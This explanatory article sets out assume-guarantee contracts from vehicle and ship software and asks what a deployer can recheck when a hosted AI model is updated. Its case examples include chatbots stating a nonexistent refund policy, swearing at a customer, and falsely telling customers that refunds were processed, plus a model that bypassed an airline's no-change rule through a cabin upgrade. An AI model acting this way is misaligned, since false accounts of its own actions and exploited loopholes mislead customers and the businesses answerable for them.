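# Assume-guarantee contracts for AI model updates: what a deployer can check without repeating the developer's evaluation

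## What changes in a deployed AI system, and who can check it?

An assume-guarantee contract is a systems engineering method for dividing up the work of showing that a machine is safe. It states what a component may assume about its surroundings and what it guarantees as long as those assumptions hold. Researchers in vehicle software have used such contracts to do the laborious proof once, in the laboratory, so that the car only has to run a quick check that new software fits.

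The developer, the company that builds an AI model, runs a long series of safety tests, called the full evaluation, before releasing it. The deployer, the company that runs the model in its own product, then faces repeated updates to the model and the software around it. For each update, the deployer needs to know whether the old test results still apply, and it usually has to find out using its own data and budget.

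Suppose a retailer's customer-service agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model that Anthropic hosts and sells access to over the internet. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic told customers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire this model on 30 November, and it recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. Requests to the old model fail after the retirement date, so the retailer had two months to decide whether to accept a model it had not built and could not inspect. Anthropic advises customers to test thoroughly before switching, but they have to work out what to test and what counts as a pass.

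Some differences appear immediately. Newer Claude models reject requests that change the "temperature", a setting for how random the answers are, so a retailer that had lowered it to get more consistent replies gets an error message on the first try. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, a 2026 guide to language models in industrial control, treats broken output formats as more likely than worse reasoning and easier for software to catch.

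Conduct is harder to check. The new model may stop declining refunds outside the return window or handing angry customers to a human, and the deployer is held responsible for such mistakes. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, to buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, under a policy that did not exist. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal rejected the argument (University of Sydney, 2026). In January 2024 the parcel firm DPD switched off part of its support chatbot after it swore at a customer and criticised the company. DPD blamed a system update from the day before, according to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*.

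### Kinds of update

A new hosted model is only one kind of change to a deployed AI system. The table lists six kinds of update and who has what is needed to check each one. "Weights" are the learned numbers that make up a model, and "field data" are records of real use.

| Update | Who makes the change | Who has the weights | Who has the tests | Who has the field data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New hosted version | Developer or cloud host | Developer | Developer, plus the deployer's own cases | Deployer |
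| Fine-tune or adapter | Deployer | Deployer if the weights are downloadable, otherwise developer | Developer for the original model, deployer for its task | Deployer |
| Compression to lower precision | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Developer, for the original precision | Deployer |
| Prompt, tools or documents | Deployer | Same party as before | Deployer | Deployer |
| New filter | Developer, host or deployer | The filter's maker | The filter's maker | Deployer |
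| Swapped perception module | Supplier builds it, vehicle maker installs it | Supplier | Supplier for the module, vehicle maker for the vehicle | Vehicle maker or operator |

The developer decides when new hosted versions arrive. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, at least three months for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, both from 2025, go out of service on 11 December 2026. Google also lets customers use a "latest" name, which it points to a new model at every release, with two weeks' notice by email. On 19 May 2026, the name gemini-flash-latest began to refer to Gemini 3.5 Flash (Tech Dev Notes, 2026).

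Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and none of its upgrade settings keeps an old model running permanently. Customers can switch when a new default appears, switch when the old version expires, or refuse automatic upgrades, in which case the product stops working on the retirement date.

Other changes come without a version number. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite three faults that degraded Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 while its interface stayed the same, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests. In their own trial, Sonnet 4's code for a database function passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspect an unannounced change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary randomness could have produced the same result.

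Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on one's own examples. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained for the same purpose while the original weights stay unchanged. Intercom, a maker of customer-service software, was spending $250,000 a month on one summarisation task with OpenAI's GPT, according to the podcast Chain of Thought. It moved the task to a fine-tuned version of Qwen, a Chinese model with 14 billion weights. A company that holds the weights can run any test it can pay for, but nobody else has evaluated its particular version.

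Deployers that fine-tune on a developer's servers are in a worse position. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models together with their base model, and from 6 January 2027 it will accept no new self-serve fine-tuning jobs. It will retire GPT-4.1 eight days later, so a deployer with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will lose the model just after losing the self-serve option for fine-tuning a replacement.

Compression stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Whoever runs the model can do this, and a customer of a hosted service is unlikely to notice. Chishti and colleagues point out that when behaviour drifts, a deployer cannot tell whether the cause is new weights, a new safety policy, the serving system or chance.

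Changes to prompts, tools and documents can affect an agent as much as a new model can. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* lists a new prompt template, a major change to the document collection and a new model version as triggers for a re-test.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes comparing each new configuration's outputs with earlier baselines to catch weakened refusals or new factual errors.

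In 2024, Intercom gave its agent, Fin, the whole conversation to read instead of a summary, which looked like an obvious improvement. With more context, however, Fin began telling customers that it had already processed their refunds, which it had no means of doing. An automated judge, a second language model that looks for unsupported statements, flagged these claims. Intercom blocked the release and took about two months to produce a version that was better on both counts.

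Filters are separate programs that block certain requests or answers. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards against dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, for a few trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. Test results for a model with its filter do not carry over to the model alone. The host can change the filter too. In 2024, Microsoft's *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service* announced a new default filter for new deployments. Existing deployments stayed as they were, and customers could build their own filters.

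The perception module is closest to traditional engineering. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, use the example of a model that classifies British road signs for a self-driving car. In their lifecycle, engineers verify the model before they integrate, monitor and update it. Each new version therefore sends the engineers back to an earlier stage.

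One company can be both a developer and a deployer. Intercom deploys OpenAI's models, and it is the developer for the shops that use its agent, Fin. Those shops write their own guidance for Fin, and until recently they had few ways to test it. Intercom's *Announcing Evals and Releases* quotes one customer on how they used to handle a guidance change: "we'd ship it and watch production".

### Two directions of change

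When the developer changes the model, the deployer must decide whether to accept the new version. It normally comes with a fresh evaluation, but that evaluation doesn't establish how well the model fits the deployer's product. Chishti and colleagues argue that a developer cannot anticipate every customer's formats, billing rules and error handling. The developer's release notes describe general improvements, but *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that an update can raise average accuracy and still break individual cases that used to work.

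When the deployer makes the change, it knows the product well, but the developer's evaluation now describes a different model. The deployer would still like to rely on that evaluation. For example, a retailer that fine-tunes a model on its own support transcripts does not want to retest from scratch whether the model refuses to help with a weapon, but even harmless-looking training can weaken such refusals.

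Developers themselves reuse old evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on the company's earlier assessment of Fable 5, a more capable model that Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and reports no new concerning properties in Opus 5. This shortcut is reasonable for a company that has both models and all the tests, but a deployer has neither the models nor the tests.

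A single update can also involve both directions. If the developer retires the base model that a deployer's adapter was built for, the deployer has to accept a new model and then modify that one too.

### Why the deployer cannot just repeat the evaluation

Cost is an obstacle mainly for smaller deployers. Running nine models through nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Running everything eight times, enough to show how reliable the agents are, would cost roughly $320,000. Split evenly, that is about $4,400 per model for one pass and $36,000 for eight. A bank could pay that for each major update, but a small shop could not.

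A single benchmark can also be expensive to run. *EarlyEval*, a 2026 study of cheaper testing, reports that running one model once through a set of software tasks cost more than $2,200.

*EarlyEval* (2026) notes that frequent testing is impractical for many practitioners when a development cycle involves dozens of such runs. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) estimates that organisations that test continuously spend 10% to 15% of their total language model running costs on testing.

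Some relevant tests are cheap. Running an agent once through the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, costs at most $180 in Hugging Face's table. But the result is weak evidence. On the original version of those tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time. An agent's success rate on τ-bench can also fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when it has to succeed in all eight runs.

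Deployers cannot buy access to some test questions, because developers and testing bodies keep them private so that models don't train on them and score too well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 corrects a chart of scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. Anthropic had trained the model on both public parts of ARC-AGI-1, so it replaced the public-set scores with scores from a semi-private set that it had not trained on. A deployer can download the public puzzles, but a good score on them would no longer mean much. ARC-AGI-1 measures ability, but the same reasoning applies to safety tests.

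The remaining barrier is access to the weights. Tests that examine a model's internal workings need them, and a customer of a hosted service can only send and receive text. Developers also test versions that no customer gets, such as snapshots from the middle of training and variants without the safety training. The report for Claude Opus 4.7 runs to 232 pages, according to allthings.how's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, and covers alignment tests and checks for catastrophic risk as well as ordinary benchmarks. A deployer can read such a report but cannot rerun most of its tests.

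### What a contract would have to settle

Car makers face a comparable shortage of testing because vehicles combine software and hardware in too many ways to verify in advance. In *Using Multi-Viewpoint Contracts for Negotiation of Embedded Software Updates*, Holthusen, Quinton and colleagues (2016) proposed that engineers prove in the laboratory, separately for each component, that it meets its contract. The car would then check whether the contracts are compatible, perhaps overnight while parked. In their example, a component that calculates the car's path assumes that an object-recognition service will answer within 100 time units. If a new recogniser's contract guarantees that response time, nobody has to verify the path calculation again. The assumption does not cover whether the recogniser can tell a pedestrian from a lamp post.

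In a contract with the retailer, the developer might promise that the model will not quote a refund policy that is missing from the documents it receives. In return, the retailer would supply its full current policy, leave the filter on and connect only approved tools. According to Chishti and colleagues, providers of hosted models define no behavioural specification that a deployer could test against. The "production contracts" they propose instead are pass marks that the deployer sets alone, so the developer promises nothing. With a two-sided contract, an update would raise three questions.

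**Does the changed part still meet its guarantees?** A deployer can check some guarantees quickly. Intercom tests new models on transcripts of real support conversations and then in live trials, and it had results for GPT-4.1 within 48 hours of release, according to OpenAI's *Intercom's three lessons for creating a sustainable AI advantage* (2025). Those tests cover skills such as following instructions and calling the right tool. They are a poor guide to how a model handles dangerous requests, which rarely appear in support transcripts.

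**Do the surroundings still meet the assumption?** The deployer knows more about this than the developer, who cannot see the product. Fin made false refund promises because the material given to the model had changed. Surroundings also change without anyone deciding it, for example when customers start asking about products that did not exist during the test.

**Is the promise enough for the whole system to be safe?** Holthusen and colleagues could largely skip this step because they wrote the whole system's requirements directly into the contracts. That is hard when a requirement is something like "treat customers fairly and do not give away money". In one customer-service test, the airline's rules forbade changes to a basic economy booking, and the model was supposed to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 instead upgraded the passenger's cabin first and then changed the flights, which the rules allowed.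 In its announcement, quoted in dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025), Anthropic called the solution legitimate. An airline might regard it as good service or as a hole in its fare rules, and could not tell which from a promise to follow the written rules.

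## How does a contract divide a safety proof between two parties?

Contracts of this kind began in ordinary software. In the method Bertrand Meyer popularised as "design by contract", whoever calls a function must meet a stated condition, and the function must then deliver a stated result. Car and aircraft makers wanted something similar for the parts they bought, because faults often appeared only when they put the parts together. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2008 industry survey in which 63% of integration, test and verification tasks in the car industry ran late, more than in any other phase.

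They describe a contract as the technical counterpart of the legal agreement between manufacturer and supplier. The supplier proves that its part satisfies the contract, and the manufacturer proves that the contracts together make the product safe, without having to look inside the part.

### A car that must stop in time

Suppose a car drives at up to 20 metres per second (72 km/h) on dry roads, by day and by night, and has to stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. One supplier makes the perception module, which detects the obstacle and commands the brakes, and another makes the brakes.

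The brakes slow the car by 5 m/s every second, so braking from 20 m/s takes 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres. Before that, the car travels 20 × 0.2 = 4 metres while the perception module processes the image, then 20 × 0.3 = 6 metres before the brakes take effect. In total, the car needs 50 metres to stop.

| | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Perception module | Speed at most 20 m/s | Detects the obstacle at 60 m or more, sends the brake command within 0.2 s, holds it until the car stops |
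| Brakes | Speed at most 20 m/s, dry road, command held until the car stops | Begin braking within 0.3 s, slow the car by at least 5 m/s² |
| Whole car | Speed at most 20 m/s, dry road | Stops before the obstacle |

The car has 60 metres and needs 50. Anyone can check that from the table without owning a camera or a brake disc.

### Contracts as sets of runs

In *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) build the theory on runs. A run is one complete history of everything relevant, which here includes the speed, the light, the road surface, the distance at detection and the two delays. A component M is the set of runs that can occur when it is in place. The assumption A and the guarantee G are also sets of runs. For the perception module, A contains every run in which the car stays at or below 20 m/s.

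A component satisfies its contract if

M ∩ A ⊆ G.

In words, every run that the component allows and that meets the assumption also meets the guarantee. The same condition can be written M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of runs that break the assumption. So each run of the component must either meet the guarantee or break the assumption at some point, whether before or after the component fails. If the module misses an obstacle while the driver is doing 30 m/s, it has still kept its contract, because that speed breaks the assumption.

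Researchers usually replace G with G ∪ ¬A and call the result a saturated contract. Exactly the same components satisfy it, and the formulas for combining contracts become shorter.

Two quick tests rule out useless contracts. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) restates them for AI agents. A contract is consistent if some component could satisfy it (G ∪ ¬A is not empty), and compatible if some environment could meet its assumption (A is not empty). A contract that assumes a road is both wet and dry is incompatible, so every component trivially satisfies it.

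These tests catch only gross mistakes. A perception contract that promises a delay below zero still counts as consistent, because a component could satisfy it by having only runs above 20 m/s. A component with no runs at all satisfies every contract, since the empty set is a subset of every set. But real brakes have no control over which commands they receive. *OCRA*, by Cimatti, Dorigatti and Tonetta, describes a contract-checking tool that separately tests whether a component is "receptive", meaning that it accepts any input the assumption allows.

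### Combining contracts

When two components work in the same car, only the runs that both allow can happen. Their combined guarantee is therefore G₁ ∩ G₂. The combined assumption, for saturated contracts, is

(A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂).

The left half requires the surroundings to meet the assumptions of both parts. The right half removes any requirement that the parts meet for each other. The brakes' contract assumes that the command stays on until the car stops, and the perception module guarantees this. A run in which the command drops out early breaks the module's guarantee, so it falls into the right half, and nobody outside the car has to prevent it. The car still depends on the driver to keep its speed at or below 20 m/s and on the weather to keep the road dry.

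Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2015), in *Contract Theories*, derive the formula as the largest assumption under which each part's guarantee ensures that the other part's assumption holds. They call two contracts compatible if at least one environment satisfies the combined assumption. The maker of a particular car wants every situation the car will meet to satisfy it, which is a stricter condition.

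A single component can also have several contracts, one for each viewpoint. The perception supplier's timing team might promise the 0.2-second delay as long as the processor is not overloaded, while its vision team promises detection at 60 metres as long as the lens is clean. The module has to satisfy both contracts, and their conjunction, for saturated contracts, is (A₁ ∪ A₂, G₁ ∩ G₂).

The union of the assumptions follows from saturation. If the lens is dirty but the processor is free, the promise about distance no longer applies, but the promise about delay still does. In the 2007 report by Benveniste and colleagues, one contract describes normal operation as long as a control unit works, and a second rules out a dangerous output as long as a monitoring unit works. Their conjunction assumes only that the two units do not fail at the same time.

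The union also has a drawback, because it accepts any environment that meets even one of the assumptions. Benveniste and colleagues warn that the rule can accept every environment when the viewpoints concern different variables. A manufacturer does better to check each viewpoint's assumption separately.

### Replacing a component

A new contract (A′, G′) refines an old one (A, G) if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. Cimatti and Tonetta, in *A Property-Based Proof System for Contract-Based Design*, give the exact condition:

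A ⊆ A′ and G′ ∩ A ⊆ G.

The new contract must allow every environment that the old one allowed. Its guarantee must be at least as strong as the old one in those environments, but the supplier can choose any guarantee for other environments.

If a new perception module M′ satisfies the new contract, and the new contract refines the old one, then M′ can replace the old module.

1. Take any run of M′ that meets the old assumption A.
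2. Since A ⊆ A′, the run also meets the new assumption A′.
3. M′ satisfies the new contract, so the run meets the new guarantee G′.
4. The run now lies in both G′ and A, and G′ ∩ A ⊆ G, so it meets the old guarantee G.

M′ therefore also satisfies the old contract. The manufacturer's proof used nothing about the old module except that contract, so it holds for M′ without new brake tests. If the surroundings met the old assumption, they also meet the new one.

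The result extends to several parts at once. If two contracts are compatible and each supplier refines its own, the refined contracts are also compatible, and their combination refines the old combination. Benveniste and colleagues call this independent implementability. It lets the perception supplier and the brake supplier ship updates at the same time without coordinating.

All this depends on the contracts covering everything that matters. Both versions must use the same variables in the same sense, so that a distance of 60 metres is not measured from the camera in one and from the bumper in the other. The new perception module might also take more processor time and slow the brake software on the same chip. If the brakes' contract contains no assumption about processor time, every formula still passes its check, but the car stops late. Benveniste and colleagues list interference through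 shared resources, failure modes and failure rates among the things that specifications between manufacturers and suppliers often leave out.

### Updates that are not refinements

Now the perception supplier offers an update that detects obstacles at 55 metres and takes 0.4 seconds. Both figures break the old contract, so the substitution result does not apply. The car can still stop in time. It travels 8 metres during the longer delay, 6 metres before the brakes take effect and 40 metres while braking, a total of 54 metres, which is within the 55-metre detection range.

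Cimatti and Tonetta (2014), in *Contracts-refinement proof system for component-based embedded systems*, give the general form of this recheck. It has two conditions:

- The contracts of the parts, together with the way the parts are connected, imply the contract of the whole.
- For each part, the assumption of the whole and the contracts of the other parts imply that part's assumption.

They prove that these conditions hold exactly when every set of components that satisfy their contracts forms a correct system. In the car, the sum of 54 metres establishes the guarantee. To check the assumptions, the manufacturer confirms that the new module still holds the brake command and that its contract assumes nothing beyond a speed of 20 m/s. The perception supplier still has to show that the module detects obstacles at 55 metres within 0.4 seconds.

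The old contract was stricter than these brakes required. The car stops in time whenever the detection distance minus 20 times the delay is at least 46 metres. That difference is 56 metres for the old module and 47 metres for the new one. If the manufacturer had put that single inequality in the contract, the update would have been an ordinary refinement. However, separate figures for distance and delay are easier to test, and another part of the car, such as a warning display, may rely on the 60-metre detection distance.

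A recheck of this sort is valid only for the combination of parts checked. Suppose the brake supplier also has an update, which raises the brake lag to 0.4 seconds. With the old perception module, the car needs 4 + 8 + 40 = 52 metres out of 60, so the brake update passes. The perception update passed with the old brakes. With both updates installed, the car needs 8 + 8 + 40 = 56 metres but has only 55, so it hits the obstacle at about 3 m/s. Updates that are refinements cannot conflict in this way. A manufacturer that accepts updates meeting a weaker condition than refinement has to know which parts will be installed together and check that combination.

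The update also uses up a margin that no contract recorded. If rain cuts the braking to 4 m/s², braking alone takes 50 metres. With the old module, the car would need 60 metres in total to stop and have exactly 60, but with the new one it needs 64 and has 55. Both modules pass the contract check because the car's assumption doesn't cover wet roads.

A second update increases the detection range to 70 metres and keeps the old delay of 0.2 seconds, but its contract also assumes daylight. The old contract covered night driving, so A ⊆ A′ fails and the new contract is not a refinement, despite the longer range. The recheck of the whole car also fails, because neither the car's assumption nor the brakes' contract implies daylight. The manufacturer could still use the update by selling the car for daytime use only, or by keeping the old module for night driving.

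### When each promise depends on the other

The brakes rely on the perception module to hold the command. If the module in turn holds the command only while the brakes keep slowing the car, each guarantee supplies the other's assumption. This circular dependence does not by itself prove that both guarantees hold.

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) shows when that conclusion is wrong. Two variables, c and d, start at 0. One process keeps copying d into c, and the other keeps copying c into d. The first process guarantees that c is always 0, assuming that d is always 0, and the second guarantees that d is always 0, assuming that c is always 0. Together, the processes do keep both variables at 0.

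If the property is instead "eventually equals 1", the first process guarantees that c eventually equals 1, assuming that d does, because it copies d. The second process guarantees that d eventually equals 1, assuming that c does. Both contracts are true, yet both variables stay at 0 forever.

"Always 0" can fail only at a particular moment. One process would have to break its guarantee first, while its assumption still held, and its contract forbids that. "Eventually 1" can fail without any such moment, because a process can fail to act forever without taking a wrong step. Computer scientists call properties like "always 0" safety properties. In the car, "the brakes never release early" is one of them. But if the module sends its command only after the brakes have built up pressure, and the brakes build up pressure only after the command arrives, both can keep waiting until the car hits the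 obstacle.

The argument about going first needs a stricter contract than M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, which applies only to whole runs. Suppose the module misses an obstacle at 15 m/s, and an hour later the driver exceeds 20 m/s. The run breaks the assumption, so the formula allows the earlier miss. Abadi and Lamport close this gap by requiring the guarantee to hold at least one step longer than the assumption.

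Cimatti and Tonetta's 2014 conditions are conservative enough to avoid this trap. Each part's assumption must follow from the other contracts, where each contract is read as an implication from its assumption to its guarantee. In the example, the second process's contract also permits a run in which both variables are always 1, so it does not imply that d is always 0. The check therefore rejects the circular pair, including the harmless version.

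### The assumption as a duty

Some tools treat a contract as only the statement "if A, then G". Cimatti and colleagues call this a weak assumption and contrast it with contracts that require the surroundings to make A true. Under these contracts, a design that breaks a part's assumption is wrong even if no accident follows.

The two readings give different results when a car has a backup part. Suppose the main perception module can stop the car by day and by night, and the manufacturer adds a backup module whose contract assumes daylight. If the contracts are read as implications, the check passes because they still prove that the car stops. Under the duty reading, the check fails because night driving violates the backup's assumption. This result is more useful to the manufacturer because it reveals that the backup guarantees nothing at night.

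Implications also cause trouble with updates if engineers compare only the runs. A new version with fewer runs then counts as a refinement, so a supplier can produce one by deleting night-time runs from its model of the module, even though night will still occur. Cimatti and Tonetta give this as the reason a refinement must never narrow the assumption, even where "if A, then G" is enough to describe a single component's behavior.

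Treating the assumption as a duty also shows who has to repair a fault. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a policy service must supply valid authorisation data, and an AI agent must then keep refunds within the authorised limit. Their software reports a failed assumption separately from a broken guarantee, so a retailer would know whether to check its policy service or the agent.

### What to recheck after a change

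The definitions determine which parts of the proof remain valid after a change. In the table, a new contract is "looser" if the old contract refines it, and "tighter" if it refines the old contract.

| What changes | Component against its contract | Contracts against each other | Surroundings against the car's assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| New component, same contract | Recheck the new component | Still valid | Still valid |
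| New component, tighter contract | Recheck the new component | Compare the new contract with the old one | Still valid |
| New component, contract that does not refine the old one | Recheck the new component | Recheck the car's guarantee and every part's assumption | Recheck if the car's assumption has to change |
| Same component, looser contract | Still valid | Recheck the car's guarantee and every part's assumption | Still valid |
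| Same component, tighter contract | Recheck the component | Compare the new contract with the old one | Still valid |
| Surroundings change | Still valid | Recheck if the car's assumption has to change | Recheck |
| Stricter requirement for the whole car | Still valid | Recheck the car's guarantee | Still valid |

The last row can take very little work. If a regulator demands that the car stop 5 metres short of the obstacle, the original car needs 55 of its 60 metres and passes. With the 55-metre module, it needs 59 metres and fails. Neither supplier has to run any tests to work this out.

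Software can compare contracts and find real errors in them. Cimatti and Tonetta used a tool called OCRA to check the published contracts for an aircraft's wheel brakes, and found inaccuracies. The brakes must respond to the pedal within 10 time units, assuming that the two pedal signals agree and at most one fault occurs. OCRA checks each level of the design separately, so the work grows slowly as engineers add levels. For contracts in a simple logic with discrete time steps, standard methods always give an answer. No method can decide every case that involves continuous time and motion, such as a braking car. In some of these cases OCRA may find a counterexample, but in others it may be unable to prove that none exists.

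Some assumptions about the brakes' surroundings are easier to check than others. A speedometer shows whether the car is below 20 m/s, but checking that the road is dry takes a sensor or a careful driver. If the manufacturer starts selling the car in a rainy country, the brakes still satisfy their contract, but that contract guarantees nothing on a wet road. The brake supplier would have to prove a new contract that covers rain.

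Showing that a component satisfies its contract usually takes the most work. The perception supplier has to cover every kind of obstacle, light and background in which the module might miss something at 60 metres, and according to the table, it has to do this work whenever the module itself changes. Tests alone are not enough because, as Benveniste and colleagues point out, a test can show that a component violates its contract but cannot prove that it satisfies it. A module that learned from examples will also miss some obstacles, so an honest supplier would have to promise a probability of detection instead of a certainty. The manufacturer can reduce the work by storing each component with the contracts that its supplier has already proved. When a new design needs such a component, the manufacturer then only has to compare the stored contract with the one the design requires.

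## How are software updates in vehicles and other machines checked in the field?

Carmakers now send software updates to cars over the air. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues, 2026) reports that BMW has delivered such updates to more than 10 million vehicles. It also mentions a Jeep update after which vehicles lost drive power, and a Tesla update that often disabled Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. A modern vehicle can contain 70 to 150 control units, small computers that each run their own software. Owners may install some updates and skip others, so no manufacturer can test every combination that results.

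Since 2016, research groups have developed several ways to check an update's contract against the rest of the machine, mostly for cars and ships.

### A search for a working configuration

Holthusen and colleagues divide the checking between the laboratory and the car. In the laboratory, engineers prove that each component satisfies its contract, either by hand or with model checking, in which a computer examines every state a program can reach. The car then needs only the contracts to check whether they can all hold at once on its hardware.

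The car uses a model of itself with three parts. The software model is the set of contracts. The platform model, which never changes, describes the processors and how they divide their time among tasks. The configuration is everything the car may change: which components run, which component supplies each service, which processor runs each task and which tasks take priority. The contracts are compatible if at least one configuration satisfies every assumption, provided the system's environment also behaves as assumed.

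An update arrives as a request to add, remove or replace a component, together with that component's contract. A program in the car, the negotiation controller, answers either "no" or "yes" with a configuration that works. It cannot simply try every configuration, because ten program threads alone can have 3,628,800 different orders of priority. Instead, it narrows the search step by step:

1. The controller describes all candidate configurations with a set of constraints. One constraint, for example, is that every service a component needs must come from exactly one other component.
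2. It picks a candidate and passes it to separate analysis programs, such as one for timing and one for the order in which components call each other.
3. If an analysis program rejects the candidate, it returns a new constraint that rules out the fault.
4. The controller picks another candidate that meets all the constraints, and continues until one passes every analysis or none is left.

One rejection can eliminate many candidates. If the timing program finds that a task may miss its deadline, the same is true in every other configuration with the same tasks on the same processors and the same higher-priority tasks. If one component misuses another's service, the controller rules out that connection for every choice of processors and priorities. The search can run overnight, so memory is a tighter limit than time.

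### Adding lane detection to a parking assistant

In the worked example, a car has one processor and a parking assistant. The assistant gets its route from a path calculator, which relies on an object recogniser to identify obstacles. The car stores a plain recogniser, which only recognises objects, and a masking recogniser, which can also mask them. The path calculator currently uses the masking recogniser.

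The update adds lane detection, which needs object recognition, masking and a new steering component. The two functions have these time limits:

| Function | Runs every | Must finish within |
|---|---|---|
| Parking assistant | 200 time units | 150 time units |
| Lane detection | 100 time units | 75 time units |

The controller first matches services to components. Only the masking recogniser offers masking, so lane detection has to use it for that. Either recogniser can do the recognition, but each can do it for only one component, which leaves two possible arrangements. Both pass the check on the order of calls, which requires the car to initialise the path calculator before using it.

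One arrangement leaves the parking assistant unchanged and gives lane detection the plain recogniser. Lane detection then needs up to 90 of every 100 time units, or 90% of the processor. The parking assistant needs 30 of every 200, or 15%. The total of 105% would overload the processor whatever the priorities, so the controller rejects the arrangement.

The other arrangement swaps the recognisers, and the load then fits. The slower, plain recogniser now serves the parking assistant, which runs half as often, so that recogniser's share of the load halves. The masking recogniser needs only 10 time units to recognise objects, so that task's share rises only from 5% to 10%.

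The controller now only has to set the priorities. The parking assistant can wait for a complete run of lane detection and still finish within 150 time units. Lane detection would miss its limit if it had to wait for the plain recogniser. The controller therefore gives lane detection priority and accepts the update.

The car only has to add up worst-case running times, because engineers have already done the difficult part in the laboratory. Each contract gives these times for a particular type of processor, and proving them requires elaborate program analysis.

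The swap also changed the parking assistant, although nobody had sent an update for it. The assistant now depends on a different recogniser, and no contract in the example covers how well the old or new recogniser identifies objects.

When Holthusen and colleagues published, they had a program that matched services, but they had not connected it to the timing analysis and were still working out how to turn timing failures into constraints. The example therefore shows that the method makes sense, but not how long the search would take in a real car.

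### From the car to the manufacturer's servers

Step-Up!CPS, a three-year German research project, applied contracts to every stage of an update, from design to operation. *Project Overview for Step-Up!CPS* (Strathmann, Hake and colleagues, 2021) describes the project's aim as modular updates for safety-critical machines. *Incremental Contract-based Verification of Software Updates for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bebawy, Guissouma and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the project, proposes rechecking only the changed modules and their immediate surroundings. It tries this with two types of update to adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows the car behind slower traffic.

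Guissouma, Hohl and colleagues (2022), in *Lifecycle Management of Automotive Safety-Critical Over the Air Updates*, then measured how much work this saves. Their cruise control came in 48 variants, with different radar sensors, software versions and extra features. They prepared three updates:

| Update | Contract that changes | Contract checks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct excessive braking and acceleration | None | 0 | None |
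| Limit the speed to 120 km/h | Cruise control at a set speed | 10 | 12.81 s |
| Reduce switching between throttle and brake | Switching between controls | 16 | 17.14 s |

Checking every contract in all 48 variants from scratch took 37 minutes. A shortcut saves time because the variants share most of their contracts. Engineers also don't need to recheck anything further up if a changed contract still fits the contract of the larger unit around it. The example is small, and Guissouma and colleagues point out that it does not use data from a real fleet.

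In this system, the contract check runs on the manufacturer's servers. To request an update, a car sends a description of its hardware and software. The server compares this with the combinations engineers have already approved and sends the update if it finds a match. The car does not negotiate, but after installation it runs a monitor, a program that checks the new module for breaches of its contract.

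Checking on a server suits a manufacturer that can list all its variants. Some machines have too many possible configurations to check in advance, and Holthusen and colleagues designed their search for these. A company that combines a hosted AI model with its own prompts, documents and tools is closer to the second case, because the model's developer has never seen that combination.

Ships add another complication because different companies supply, assemble and operate the equipment. *Continuous Contract Based Verification of Updates in Maritime Shipboard Equipment* (2021), also from Step-Up!CPS, describes how these companies could exchange contracts without revealing their designs. A supplier can send the contract for a planned update before writing the code, so the integrator, the company that puts the ship's systems together, can find conflicts while they are still cheap to fix.

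The example is a collision-avoidance system that gets a new module for suggesting manoeuvres. Traffic analysis takes up to 50 milliseconds, collision detection up to 200 and the new module up to 500, so a suggestion can take up to 750 milliseconds in total. The contract check fails at first because the contract for the whole system has no guarantee about manoeuvres. The integrator adds a guarantee that a suggestion will arrive within 750 milliseconds, and adds a matching assumption for the captain's display.

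After that, the contracts fit together, but the supplier still has to test whether the real module finishes within 500 milliseconds. A more basic obstacle is that suppliers often describe their equipment only in ordinary prose, so somebody has to turn the description into a formal contract before any software can check it.

### Sharing a computer safely

Timing contracts are of little use if another program can take the processor at the wrong moment. This risk is growing because carmakers are moving software from many small control units onto a few powerful computers. *Safeguarding Over-the-Air-Updates* (Grüttner, Schlender and colleagues, 2025) describes how the German Aerospace Center (DLR) is addressing this risk.

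In their design, every module lists the computing power, memory and device access it needs, and the resources it provides to other modules. The same format describes applications, operating systems and hypervisors (programs that divide one computer into several virtual ones). When a supplier delivers a new version of a component, an automated test compares its timing and resource contracts with those of the rest of the system.

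The hypervisor then has to keep the modules apart. It can reserve processor cores and areas of memory for a safety-critical module, or give each module fixed time slots on hardware they have to share. UP2DATE, a European project on railway and car software, also combined contracts with middleware, a layer of software between the applications and the operating system. According to the project's poster, the middleware's role is to support the update cycle.

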